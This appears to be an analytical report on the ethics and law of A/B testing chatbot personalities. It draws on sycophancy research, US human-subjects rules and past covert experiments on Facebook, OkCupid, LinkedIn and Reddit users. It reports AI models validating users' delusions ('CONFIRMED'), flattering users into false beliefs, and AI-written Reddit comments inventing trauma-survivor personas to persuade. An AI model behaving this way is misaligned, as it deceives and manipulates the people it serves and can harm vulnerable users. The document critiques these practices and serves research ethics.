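Some people clearly benefit from a sympathetic chatbot. Tappin describes experiments in the Journal of Consumer Research in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not reduce it. He also describes a four-week trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built by experts to treat mental health problems, eased symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Both studies have flaws. The loneliness researchers dropped some participants based on answers given after the experiment had begun, and the Therabot trial compared its users with people on a waiting list, which may itself make symptoms worse. Neither study compared a warmer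 chatbot with a less warm one, so they show that talking to a chatbot can help but not that making it warmer increases the benefit.

Taking away a familiar personality can also hurt users. Some reported feeling they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. These reports come from people upset enough to speak up, and none of the trials above measured the effect of losing a familiar personality. A live test can cause this loss twice, first when a user's chatbot changes without explanation and again when the test ends.

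The average effects of warmth therefore look small and go in both directions. Agreeing with users has a larger and more consistent effect. The experiments on quarrels measured this effect after a single conversation, but Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel less satisfying over time. A test that changes only warmth may well be low risk for most users, but the company has to show that the chatbot's level of agreement stayed constant.

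### The users an average hides

Suppose a warmer version makes nearly everyone slightly less lonely, by 0.05 on a four-point scale, but makes 0.15% of users lonelier by a full point. The average still improves by 0.048, so a company looking only at the average would conclude that the version was good for people, even if it had made 750 users in a test group of 500,000 markedly worse off.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company defined the warning signs, consulted outside mental health experts on the definitions and measured how often conversations matched them. It cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the numbers considerably.

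OpenAI counted people who showed warning signs, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them, and many would have been ill anyway. The estimates don't compare chatbot users with people who don't use chatbots, or users of a warmer version with users of a cooler one, so they can't show whether a personality made anyone's condition worse. They do show how many people in a fragile state a large random test will reach.

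They also show why the trials above provide so little evidence about such people. At OpenAI's rates, a group of 981 would include one or two people with heightened attachment in a given week, and probably no one with signs of psychosis or mania. People in a crisis are also less likely to sign up for a month of daily surveys. The trials found no severe harm, but we would expect that result whether or not a warmer chatbot is dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality.

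*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to value judgments that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. An automated classifier rated each conversation, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. Anthropic reported that about 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 a severe risk of distorting their actions. Milder cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

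The risk was highest where users had the most at stake personally. The classifier flagged about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and almost none about software. Tone contributed to some of the worst cases, in which Claude answered stories of persecution or a grand spiritual identity with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". But the researchers saw only transcripts, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They also found that users usually sought these answers out and accepted them readily, so changing the chatbot's manner would not remove the whole risk.

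Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot's agreement affected people's judgment across ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. Most people risk being a little too stubborn in an argument, but for someone who has stopped taking medication and hears voices, the same readiness to agree could be catastrophic. No experiment has measured how often such severe harm happens, so a company cannot call a more agreeable version low risk just because the average user will be fine.

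### Whether approval shows benefit

People tend to like the replies that mislead them. In the experiments on quarrels, participants rated agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that gave them. OpenAI's HH version also did well on similar measures.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied this conflict more directly. They compared GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary manner with three personas they created for it: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. All four answered neutral general-knowledge questions about equally well. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona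 8.7%.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four. On five-point scales, people rated the objective persona lower than the ordinary model by 0.78 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They came away less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary model. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback from the personas on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever persona had helped.

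This does not show that people prefer falsehood, because the researchers measured accuracy on test questions and approval in conversations about other subjects. People may also have rated the objective persona lower for its manner rather than for disagreeing. A version that disagreed more gracefully might be rated just as highly.

The researchers also found that neither sycophantic persona earned significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time on standard tests. If commercial chatbots are generally like this, making one more flattering may not raise its ratings, but making it franker will lower them. A company that chose between versions by approval in an A/B test would then keep whatever sycophancy the current version already has.

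Approval also changes with time. Anthropic repeated its analysis on conversations that users had rated, and found that those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preferences may conflict with people's longer-term interests, though they acknowledge that some people may really want to hand over decisions. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted. Some of those users wrote that they regretted it immediately, or that "it wasn't me". People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the researchers could identify those who had acted only from what they happened to mention, but the pattern is consistent with people often finding out only later whether advice was good.

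Approval is therefore evidence that people enjoyed a reply, but in personal matters it is poor evidence that the reply helped them. Asking users again a month later would be better, but it would still miss those who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and seemed to have acted on them, because these users kept rating those conversations favourably.

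## Do the rules for research on people cover a company's test?

In the United States, they usually don't. The main federal regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and AI companies generally pay for their own product tests. Maryland extends the same requirements to all research on people in the state, but there is no sign that it has been enforced against a technology company. The rules can still be used to judge a company's test, and a two-week trial of a more agreeable chatbot on people who don't know about it would probably fail to meet them.

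### Principles and definitions

In 1974 Congress created a commission to work out the ethical principles for research on people. The commission set out three of them in *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes:

- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, with adequate information, whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide.
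- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making the possible benefits of a study as large and its possible harms as small as one can.
- Justice means distributing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

The commission also separated research from practice. A doctor's ordinary practice is meant solely to benefit a particular patient, while research is designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. An A/B test fits neither description well. The software assigns versions at random rather than for the good of each user, but the company may only want to improve its product, not add to general knowledge.

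The Common Rule turns these principles into requirements. *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An A/B test is systematic, but a company that wants to know only whether its twelfth version does better than its eleventh can argue that the answer applies only to its own product. That argument is harder to make if the company wants to know whether warmth makes people come back, because it is then studying people. One test can serve both purposes, and often only the company's internal documents would show which one it intended. Publication is a clue, as when Nie and colleagues described Meta's tests for other developers, but under federal guidance on quality improvement, an intention to publish is not enough by itself to make a project research.

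A human subject is a living person whom a researcher obtains information about through an intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information a researcher uses. Interventions include manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, and changing how a chatbot talks to a person seems to be a clear case. A company's test would still meet this definition if the company removed names from its data, because identifiability matters only when there is no intervention or interaction.

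A study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than that of daily life or of routine physical or psychological examinations. This standard determines much of what an IRB can allow.

### What brings a study under the rule

Even a test that meets these definitions is outside the Common Rule unless a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates the research. In *There Oughta Be a Law*, Meyer (2020) counted 16 departments and agencies that had adopted the revised rule by October 2019. Selling chatbot subscriptions to one of them would not bring a company's A/B tests under the rule, because the agency would be buying a product, not supporting research. Tests of a chatbot that a company wanted to market as a medical treatment could be different, because the Food and Drug Administration has its own consent and review rules for the products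 it regulates.

Universities apply the Common Rule to more research than the law requires. An institution that receives federal money for research on people must give the government a written assurance that it will comply. Meyer notes that between 74% and 90% of institutions have historically ticked a box on the assurance form to extend this promise to all their research, whoever paid for it. HHS said in 2017 that it planned to remove the box, but noted that almost all institutions already required ethical review of such research as a matter of policy. A psychologist who studies chatbots without a grant therefore still needs her university's permission. A company could make the same promise but is not required to.

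In 2011, federal officials proposed widening the rule so that American institutions with some federal funding for research on people would apply it to all such research. A narrower proposal in 2015 covered only clinical trials. The final rule of 2017 left out both proposals, and neither would have applied to an AI company that took no federal research money.

Whether a university partner brings a study under review depends on what the partner does. If its staff deal with the participants or receive identifiable data about them, the university is normally "engaged" in the research and its IRB must review it. If they only advise on the design, or help to write up results the company has already collected, the university may conclude that it is not engaged. Cornell University's collaboration with Facebook on an experiment with users' emotions went ahead on that basis. *The Law and Ethics of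 Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) calls this "IRB laundering", meaning that a regulated institution leaves enough of the work to an unregulated one to avoid both review and consent, and describes stopping it as the most urgent reform. A partnership can also have the opposite effect. In the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI's users went through a full consent process.

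Academic journals can refuse to publish research on people that lacks ethical approval or an explanation of why it needed none. This gives company researchers who want to publish a reason to seek review. But an IRB must approve a study before it begins, and a journal usually learns of the study after it ends. A company can also avoid the journal's requirement by posting its results on its own website or not releasing them.

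### Maryland's wider law

Maryland's legislature removed the funding condition in 2002. The statute, reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations would not otherwise apply. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) advised the governor that the law keeps the federal exemptions. The same letter quoted federal advice that researchers should not have the authority to declare their own studies exempt. Under that advice, a product team presumably could not exempt its own test.

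The statute had its most prominent test in September 2014, when Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, complained to the state's attorney general, Doug Gansler, about experiments by Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. According to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*, both companies denied wrongdoing. Maryland also requires IRBs to show their minutes to anyone who asks, and Grimmelmann had requested them from both companies. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reported that Facebook refused and OkCupid didn't answer, which he took as an admission that neither had an IRB.

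Gansler said his office would review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies. Facebook maintained that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland's law applied to research done "under these circumstances". Gansler left office the following January, and there is no known enforcement action against either company or any other technology company.

Nobody has therefore tested the professors' reading of the statute in court. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* objected that this reading would put very basic experiments and modifications, in all sorts of industries, at risk of breaking the law. Whether it would depends on the definition of research, which Maryland takes from the federal rule. If every A/B test counts as research because it aims at generalizable knowledge, the objection is good, because a company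 would need an IRB's permission to compare two button colours without asking users. If product tests generally fall outside the definition, the company wouldn't need that permission, but it may not need permission to test a more agreeable chatbot either.

Enforcement would face other obstacles. The attorney general can seek a court order "to prevent" unlawful research, which is of limited use against a two-week test that has already ended. When Gansler announced his review, he noted that the companies had already stopped. It is also unclear whether the law covers a test that a company runs from California on users who include Marylanders. Schwartz (2002), an assistant attorney general, wrote to the federal research office that the law covers research "conducted in Maryland". The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Human Subject Research* (2002) described it as covering research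 "using a human subject in the State", which could more easily include such a test.

### Would an IRB waive consent?

Suppose the Common Rule did bind AI companies, and one of them wanted to give 1% of its adult users a version of its chatbot that agrees with them more often. The test would last two weeks, and the company does not want to tell the users about it. If the service had 50 million adult users, the test would include 500,000 people. An IRB could waive consent under section 46.116 of the regulation only if the test met five conditions.

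The test must involve no more than minimal risk, and the definition covers the magnitude of harm as well as its probability. The company therefore could not rely only on the argument that people hear flattery every day, from friends and from other chatbots. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 350 of these 500,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Whether the risk is minimal depends on how the new version responds when one of them describes a delusion or a plan to stop taking medication. If it agrees more readily in those cases too, the risk is more than minimal. Without evidence either way, the IRB would have no basis for finding the risk minimal.

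It must also be impracticable to do the research without the waiver. The company could argue that people may behave differently if they know about a test. The warning label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested slightly lowered people's intention to return, and a company would want to measure return visits. But it could give both arms the same notice, which would keep the comparison fair. An IRB can also alter consent without waiving it entirely, for example by letting the company tell users that it is comparing styles of reply but not which style they will get. The test would meet the condition only if volunteers were too few or too untypical to answer the company's question. With 50 million people to invite, the company should find enough volunteers, so it would have to show that they were too untypical. The test would probably fail this condition, though an IRB that cared more about typical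 users might disagree.

If researchers use identifiable private information, they must also meet a third condition by showing that they could not practicably use data without identities. The company's test could meet it, because software can count return visits by arm without giving analysts anyone's name, and can search conversations automatically for signs of harm. The test would fail if staff wanted to read whole conversations linked to accounts merely because it was convenient. Removing the account name may not be enough to conceal a person's identity, since people often tell a chatbot where they work and whom they married.

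The waiver itself must not adversely affect participants' rights or welfare, so the issue is what people lose by not being asked. A woman who knew that her chatbot might have been set to agree with her could decline to take part, or get a second opinion before she resigned. Telling her might not make her less persuadable, since the warning labels achieved so little, but it would give her a choice about a risk to her own interests. The company's test would therefore probably fail this requirement. A comparison of two greetings would meet it, because users could do little of importance with the information.

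Finally, researchers must give participants further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate. It would be appropriate here, since some people might not yet have acted on the advice. A chatbot company can do this more easily than most researchers, because it can show every participant a message with links to the conversations concerned. To meet this condition, the company needs only to commit, before the test starts, to providing the information.

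Failing one condition is enough for an IRB to refuse the waiver. A test that changed only warmth would have much better prospects.

### The exemption for benign interventions

The Common Rule exempts some low-risk studies from most of its requirements, including full IRB review. The most relevant exemption is for "benign behavioral interventions". According to the regulation's text in Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects*, these are brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. HHS (2017) published guidance from its advisory committee on research that explains how to apply these terms, but it does not have the force of law. The table applies the exemption to the same two-week test.

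| Requirement | Would the test meet it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | Yes | The company can reliably keep minors out |
| Agreement in advance | No | Nobody asks the users |
| Any deception authorised in advance | No | Users have not agreed to be kept unaware |
| Brief | No | It lasts two weeks, and the committee's limit is a few hours on one day |
| Harmless, with no significant lasting effect | Not shown | Some users may act on bad advice |
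| Not offensive or embarrassing | Doubtful | Users may feel foolish when they learn why the chatbot praised them |
| Data from participants' responses or audiovisual recording | Only in part | Written messages qualify, but automatic logs of return visits probably don't |
| Privacy protected | Yes | Analysts receive records that don't identify anyone |

Under the committee's fairly lenient standard, people may count as having agreed if they know that researchers will collect data while they do a computer task and they go ahead with it. A clear notice on the screen might therefore be enough, but a sentence deep in the terms of service would hardly make anyone what the committee calls a "knowing participant". One of the committee's examples closely resembles an A/B test. Researchers who changed the timing of a pedestrian crossing signal and filmed people's reactions could not use the exemption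 unless those people had agreed beforehand.

Deception under this exemption includes leaving people unaware of a study's nature or purpose, so a company's test could count as deceptive even if the company told no lies. Researchers may still keep the purpose secret if participants have agreed to that. In the committee's example, a restaurant asks customers to join a study and tells them that it will reveal certain aspects only at the end. It then randomly gives some of them a bill with a suggested service charge. This study qualifies for the exemption. Another study, in which a nursing home plays music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks, does not qualify because it lasts too long, even though the patients agree and the music is harmless.

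The committee recommends that researchers consider debriefing people they have deceived, but it doesn't assume a debriefing repairs every harm. It rejects a study in which students use a simulated dating app and a researcher posing as a possible date turns them down. The students have agreed to some deception, but many would still feel ashamed or humiliated, including when they learned the truth. People who had confided in a flattering chatbot might feel the same way.

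A company could redesign its test to qualify for the exemption. It could recruit adults, tell them it would withhold some details, let them use one of two versions for an hour on harmless topics, and explain everything at the end. It would learn what people thought of the versions, but not which one they returned to over two weeks. A study that doesn't qualify may still be eligible for expedited review, in which one or more experienced IRB members can approve it without a full committee meeting.

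### Are IRBs worth extending to companies?

Researchers have long complained that IRBs are slow and inconsistent. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported that seeking approval for one observational study at 43 clinics for American veterans took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. One committee exempted the study from review, and another rejected it as too risky. At that pace, a company that releases a new model every few weeks could not test a model before it was obsolete.

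The revised Common Rule addresses some of this. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, the rule expanded its exemptions in January 2019 and began requiring a single IRB for cooperative research a year later. A company that used one committee would also avoid 43 different verdicts. Committees might still disagree about what counts as minimal risk, but disagreement about hard cases is a weak reason to have no review. Speed matters most when a company needs to repair a harmful model, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Such a repair need not count as research, so a sensible rule could let it go ahead at once.

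There are also doubts about how well the system protects people. The Maryland Attorney General points researchers to *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, a 2001 case about a study of lead paint in children's homes. The state's highest court criticised IRBs in that case, doubting that committees inside research institutions were objective enough about their colleagues' work. Federal enforcement is also limited. The Office for Human Research Protections, the HHS office responsible for compliance, closed 15 evaluations of institutions in 2016 but only one in 2017 and one in 2018, according to Meyer. Harmed participants may have little recourse. *Law vs. Regulations in the Common Rule* calls the United States an international outlier because it does not require compensation for research injuries, and cites a finding that only 16% of US academic medical centres had a policy of paying for injured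 participants' care. These are reasons to want independent committees and better remedies, and they apply at least as strongly to a company that has no committee.

The purpose test is harder to defend, because whether the Common Rule treats an activity as research depends on what its organisers want to learn, not on how dangerous it is. In 2007 the federal office objected to a programme in which Michigan hospitals used a short checklist to prevent infections in intensive care, because researchers were studying the results without full IRB review. Any of those hospitals could have adopted the checklist without asking an IRB. The office relented early in 2008. "Harming Through Protection?" is one of the articles Meyer cites on the subject.

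A purpose test could have required review of OpenAI's trial of its HH update but not of the release, which exposed far more people to the same flattery. Defenders of the distinction can reply that research creates a special conflict of interest, since a researcher may benefit from exposing people to something harmful, whereas a doctor treating a patient is supposed to consider only the patient's interests. But this argument is weak for a company, which has commercial interests both when it tests a version and when it releases one.

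Sweden's Ethical Review Act of 2003 covers research in Sweden that uses a method intended to affect participants physically or psychologically, whether a university or a company carries it out. Researchers must get approval from a public authority before they start, and deliberately going ahead without it is a crime. A company that ran the two-week test from Stockholm could not avoid the Act by funding the test privately. It could still argue that a product test is not scientific work, which the Swedish definition of research requires. The Act would not cover a release to every user without any study.

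## What did earlier experiments on unwitting internet users lead to?

These experiments led to public anger, apologies and promises of stricter review, but to no known legal penalty. Four cases are well documented: Facebook's filtering of emotional posts, OkCupid's false compatibility scores, LinkedIn's variation of contact suggestions, and an experiment with AI-written comments on Reddit. LinkedIn's experiment caused the least trouble, though it involved the most people and arguably had the most at stake for them.

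### Facebook's emotional posts

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' News Feeds, where they see what their friends have shared. The experiment tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results for 689,003 people in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time.

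Software hid posts containing at least one positive word from some users, and posts containing at least one negative word from others. Each time a user loaded the page, it hid between 10% and 90% of these posts, depending on their user ID. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages. For control groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts chosen at random.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the drop in positive words amounted to about one word per person every five weeks. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations,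 well under the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues set as the threshold for an effect that matters. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that, across all of Facebook, even their smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

Word counts are also a crude guide to mood, since people may write less cheerfully because cheerfulness seems out of place, not because they feel worse. The averages don't show how the experiment affected users who were already depressed. The only condition for inclusion given in the article was that people viewed Facebook in English. Fortune (2014) quoted the privacy activist Lauren Weinstein, who wondered whether the experiment had killed anyone. This was speculation, but Facebook's data could not have ruled it out.

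Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. They told the journal, *PNAS*, that Cornell's IRB had placed the project outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment "for internal purposes". Susan Fiske, who edited the article, gave a different account, reproduced by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research. She said the authors' revision letter had claimed Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". Both accounts relied on the reasoning that Cornell's researchers had only handled results Facebook already held. But the article credits all three authors with designing the research, so "pre-existing" seems the wrong word for the data.

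The article came out in June 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the study. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that one of the researchers received hundreds of concerned emails and that the backlash surprised Facebook, the journal and the authors. Facebook and Kramer apologised. Some critics wanted the journal to retract the article, while the ethicist Michelle Meyer led a response to what some called "vitriolic criticism", according to Relias Media's *Special Report*.

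*PNAS* did not retract the Facebook study, but its editor-in-chief published a notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma accepted that Facebook had not been required to follow the Common Rule, but called it "a matter of concern" that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Facebook later set up an internal review process for research.

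### OkCupid's false scores

Six days after *PNAS* printed that notice, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid announced in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) that his company experimented on its users too. He wrote that anyone who uses the internet is "the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time" and described three of OkCupid's experiments. In one, the company removed every photo from the site for seven hours, and in another it hid the text of some profiles.

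The OkCupid experiment that upset people concerned its match percentage, which the site calculates from two users' answers to survey questions. The company told pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%. It wanted to know whether the percentage predicted compatibility or whether people got on because the site had told them they would.

OkCupid users sent more first messages when their match score was falsely high, and they were more likely to exchange four messages, which the company counts as a real conversation. OkCupid then told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. Pairs did best when they were a good match and were told so, but being told of a good match worked about as well as being one.

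Rudder mentioned neither ethical review nor prior consent, and he didn't say how many people received false scores. OkCupid did tell them the correct percentages afterwards, but this partial debriefing came too late for anyone who had already gone out with a bad match or ignored a good one. The company could have answered part of its question without lying, by showing the true percentage to some users and no percentage to others. That would have tested whether displaying a score matters, but not how a false score affects users.

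Dalton (2014), in *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea*, reported that many users felt like lab rats and that OkCupid was "utterly unapologetic". The comments below Rudder's post were more mixed. Several readers were delighted that the company's blog was back. One hoped that OkCupid hadn't cost them a relationship, and another pointed out that they could no longer tell when to trust a percentage. A third contrasted OkCupid's "honest curiosity" with Facebook's manipulation, and said they would object only if the site started matching people who were wrong for each other, although OkCupid had just said that it did this.

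The false scores also featured in the 2014 complaint to Maryland's attorney general.

### LinkedIn's suggested contacts

The professional networking site LinkedIn recommends new contacts under the heading "People You May Know". In experiments on more than 20 million people in 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied how its algorithm chose these contacts. Some users saw more people they shared many connections with, and others saw more distant acquaintances.

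Researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford analysed the results in *Science* in 2022. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* explained that the variation was ideal for testing the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that people get new jobs through acquaintances more than through close friends. The researchers credited a job to a connection if one person joined a company at least a year after the other, and the two had been connected for at least a year by then. New contacts with a moderate number of mutual friends were the most likely to lead to a job, and the likelihood fell beyond about ten mutual friends.

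LinkedIn users started 600,000 new jobs during the 2019 experiments, though most of them would have changed jobs anyway. The study found that the mix of people's contacts affects their chances of getting a job. If so, LinkedIn gave some users worse chances than others, but it is unclear how many missed a job as a result.

LinkedIn had a better excuse than OkCupid, because it was hard to know in advance which users would be worse off. Granovetter's theory favoured weaker connections, but large observational studies had found stronger ones more valuable. Medical researchers use the term equipoise for real uncertainty about which arm of an experiment is better for the people in it. Equipoise is a large part of what makes random assignment fair, but it ends once the evidence shows which arm is better. The 2015 data eventually favoured weaker connections, so a prompt analysis might have removed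 LinkedIn's excuse before the 2019 experiments began.

MIT's IRB approved the study, but the researchers were analysing experiments that LinkedIn had already run as part of its product work, so the approval doesn't show that any committee considered the users' interests beforehand. *Which Connections Really Help You Find a Job*, the researchers' popular account, presents such experiments as part of making platforms work well for everyone. Scientific American likewise focused on what the results mean for job seekers. *Science* issued no expression of concern, and there is no known apology.

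### The AI accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted about 1,700 AI-written comments there to find out how persuasive language models are in real discussions. The team told neither the members nor the volunteer moderators, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content. The team started with 34 accounts, but Reddit soon hid the comments of 21 of them from other users.

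The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three arms. In the "generic" arm, the models received only the post they were answering. In the "personalised" arm, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third arm used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher checked every comment before it was posted.

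Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The gap between personalised and generic replies could easily be due to chance, so profiling people without their knowledge gave the team no measurable benefit.

The comparison with humans is also shaky. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded those that were later deleted. It also let the models invent a persona and "share details about your past experiences", according to an instruction Willison quotes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. He pointed out that the study may therefore show only that debaters who fabricate personal stories beat those who don't. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduced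 some of the stories. One account described being a male survivor of statutory rape, another spoke "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but according to the university's account in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the rules and informed nobody until they had collected their data. According to the moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Mods Accuse AI Researchers Of Impersonating Sexual Assault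 Survivors*, the committee had authorised "values based arguments", and the team later switched to personalised and specially trained ones without consulting it again.

Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, quotes the researchers' argument that studies with consent cannot show how people behave when they don't suspect persuasion, as they wouldn't with a real manipulator. The researchers also called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible among the forum's 7,000. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving any unwitting members. That method is safer but doesn't fully replace a live experiment, because nobody can tell from an old discussion whether its author would have been persuaded by a new argument.

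The need for realism might excuse not telling individual members, but it doesn't explain why the team never approached the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators have said they would have refused. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required their permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. She would also have required a debriefing that let members withdraw their data. In her view, posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted that she might not have foreseen this.

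The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025 and answered their questions openly. The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology and a promise not to publish. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that they feared a paper in a prominent journal would turn the forum into "just another sandbox for researchers". The university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication. It replied that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

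Positions changed within days of the moderators going public on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The researchers decided not to publish and later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. It then told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. This is hard to reconcile with its warning to the principal investigator, unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator were different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation.

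Users may spot a bot without complaining, so a lack of complaints isn't necessarily a good sign for companies. The draft says that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, but MacGregor told Community Signal that he had spotted one of the accounts as a bot before he became a moderator. He suspected a foreign government was behind the account and didn't report it.

### Which features provoked objections

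The table compares the four cases. "Expected harm" means that there was reason to think, before the experiment began, that it would leave some participants worse off.

| | Facebook | OkCupid | LinkedIn | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Hid posts without saying so | Stated false scores | Varied suggestions without saying so | Invented people and experiences |
| Expected harm | Lower mood, if the theory was right | Time wasted on bad matches, good ones missed | Unclear who would lose | Distress from false stories of trauma |
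| Emotional content | The purpose of the study | Romantic hopes | Little | Abuse, race and politics |
| Possible benefit to users | A more engaging feed | A better-tested match score | More useful contacts | Better defences against manipulation |
| Publication | Journal | Company blog | Journal | Draft only |
| Reaction | Strong | Divided | Mild | Strong |

LinkedIn stands apart because it told no lies, did not set out to affect anyone's feelings and had no particular reason to expect that one group would suffer. The size of the experiments clearly didn't determine the reaction, since LinkedIn's involved about 30 times as many people as Facebook's. Publication in a prominent journal didn't determine it either, since Facebook and LinkedIn both published in one. The possible benefits also don't distinguish the cases, because every team could name one.

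Four cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. LinkedIn's study also appeared eight years after Facebook's, when people may have grown used to the idea of such tests, and its researchers could point to an IRB's approval. Presentation may have mattered a good deal too. Kramer and colleagues announced that they could lead people to experience emotions "without their awareness", an alarming way to describe an effect of one word in five weeks, whereas LinkedIn's researchers offered useful advice about finding a job.

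Public anger is therefore a poor measure of harm. A company that reviewed only the tests likely to cause a scandal would have reviewed Facebook's experiment but not LinkedIn's, although a missed job can matter far more to someone than a slightly gloomier News Feed. Deception and expected harm are better grounds for objecting to a test, because they would apply even if nobody found out about it.

By those standards, a trial of a sycophantic chatbot most resembles OkCupid's false scores. A user who asks whether her business plan is sound and is told it is brilliant may be misled as badly as an OkCupid user shown a 90% match instead of the true 30%. The chatbot company would find this harder to correct, because OkCupid knew the true percentages and could send them out afterwards, but nobody has a record of which plans were bad. A test that changed only the chatbot's warmth would, like LinkedIn's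 experiment, involve no false statements, though its subject would be closer to that of Facebook's experiment, which studied users' emotions.

### Did companies respond by publishing less?

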